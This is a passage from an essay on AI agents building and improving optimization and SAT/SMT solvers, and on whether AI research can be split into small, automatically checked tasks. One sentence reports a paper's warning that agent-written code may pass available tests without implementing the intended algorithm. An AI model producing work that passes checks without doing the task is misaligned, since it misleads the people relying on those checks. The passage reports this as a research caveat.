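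The agents then looked for patterns of their own and found five that SCIP didn't use. Three of these extensions together solved five more problems, and none of the five extensions stopped SCIP from solving a problem it had solved before. Xu and colleagues point out that SCIP 10.0 solved only two more than SCIP 9.0, but their test used 1,065 problems from MIPLIB 2017, and the standard benchmark has 240. The agents may also have found the patterns in some of the problems used for the test, and one of the extensions more than doubled the average time on six problems. The patterns were new to SCIP, but the agents often exploited them with a standard rule for tightening limits. *MILP-Evo* (2026) uses a language model to propose and repair larger parts of SCIP programs, and selects which versions to keep by running the solver.

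Other projects have focused on turning published research into working code. SMT solvers extend SAT solving to formulas that also contain, for example, arithmetic. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), an agent wrote an SMT solver that, on one kind of formula, solves nearly as many problems as mature solvers. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes another, for linear arithmetic, that outperformed the winner of the 2026 competition track for such formulas. Building it took about a month and a thousand recorded changes. Its developers can't rule out that the model had seen existing solvers' code in training. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) reports similar success with human guidance, but warns that code may pass the available tests without implementing the intended algorithm.

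None of these projects clearly produced a new method of general importance, as clause learning was. They were hardly designed to, because their agents could raise the score with known methods. Implementing known methods can still produce large speedups. CPLEX's tenfold speedup in 1998 came mostly from implementing thirty years of published theory, which is the kind of work these agents now do in hours or weeks.

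### Can AI research be divided into small tasks?

Solver research is easy to divide into small tasks because the problem is fixed, each trial takes little computation, and a program can check the answer. Some AI research is like this. Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list needed negligible computation to test, in several cases because they calculate the same result more efficiently. A developer can check such a change in a few steps of training, and an agent can try hundreds of them. For this work, the success of AI-written solvers is good evidence that small tasks can add up to real progress.

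The check is weaker for a change that alters what the model learns, because a lower loss in a small model may not carry over to a large one. Agents may still do most of the coding and testing, but someone has to decide which ideas to try in expensive, large-scale trials. Solver developers rarely face that decision on such a scale.

Even in solver research, a strict rule of keeping only changes that raise the score could have missed the largest advance. In the SAT Museum's tests, clause learning did worse than plain backtracking until Chaff added watched literals and a new guessing rule. A system that tested GRASP's clause learning alone on those problems and rejected anything slower would have discarded it. Keeping it would have required some reason to expect the other two pieces to follow.

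We can't learn from solver history how often training ideas behave like this, or how often a ranking of ideas in small models changes in large ones, because those are facts about training.
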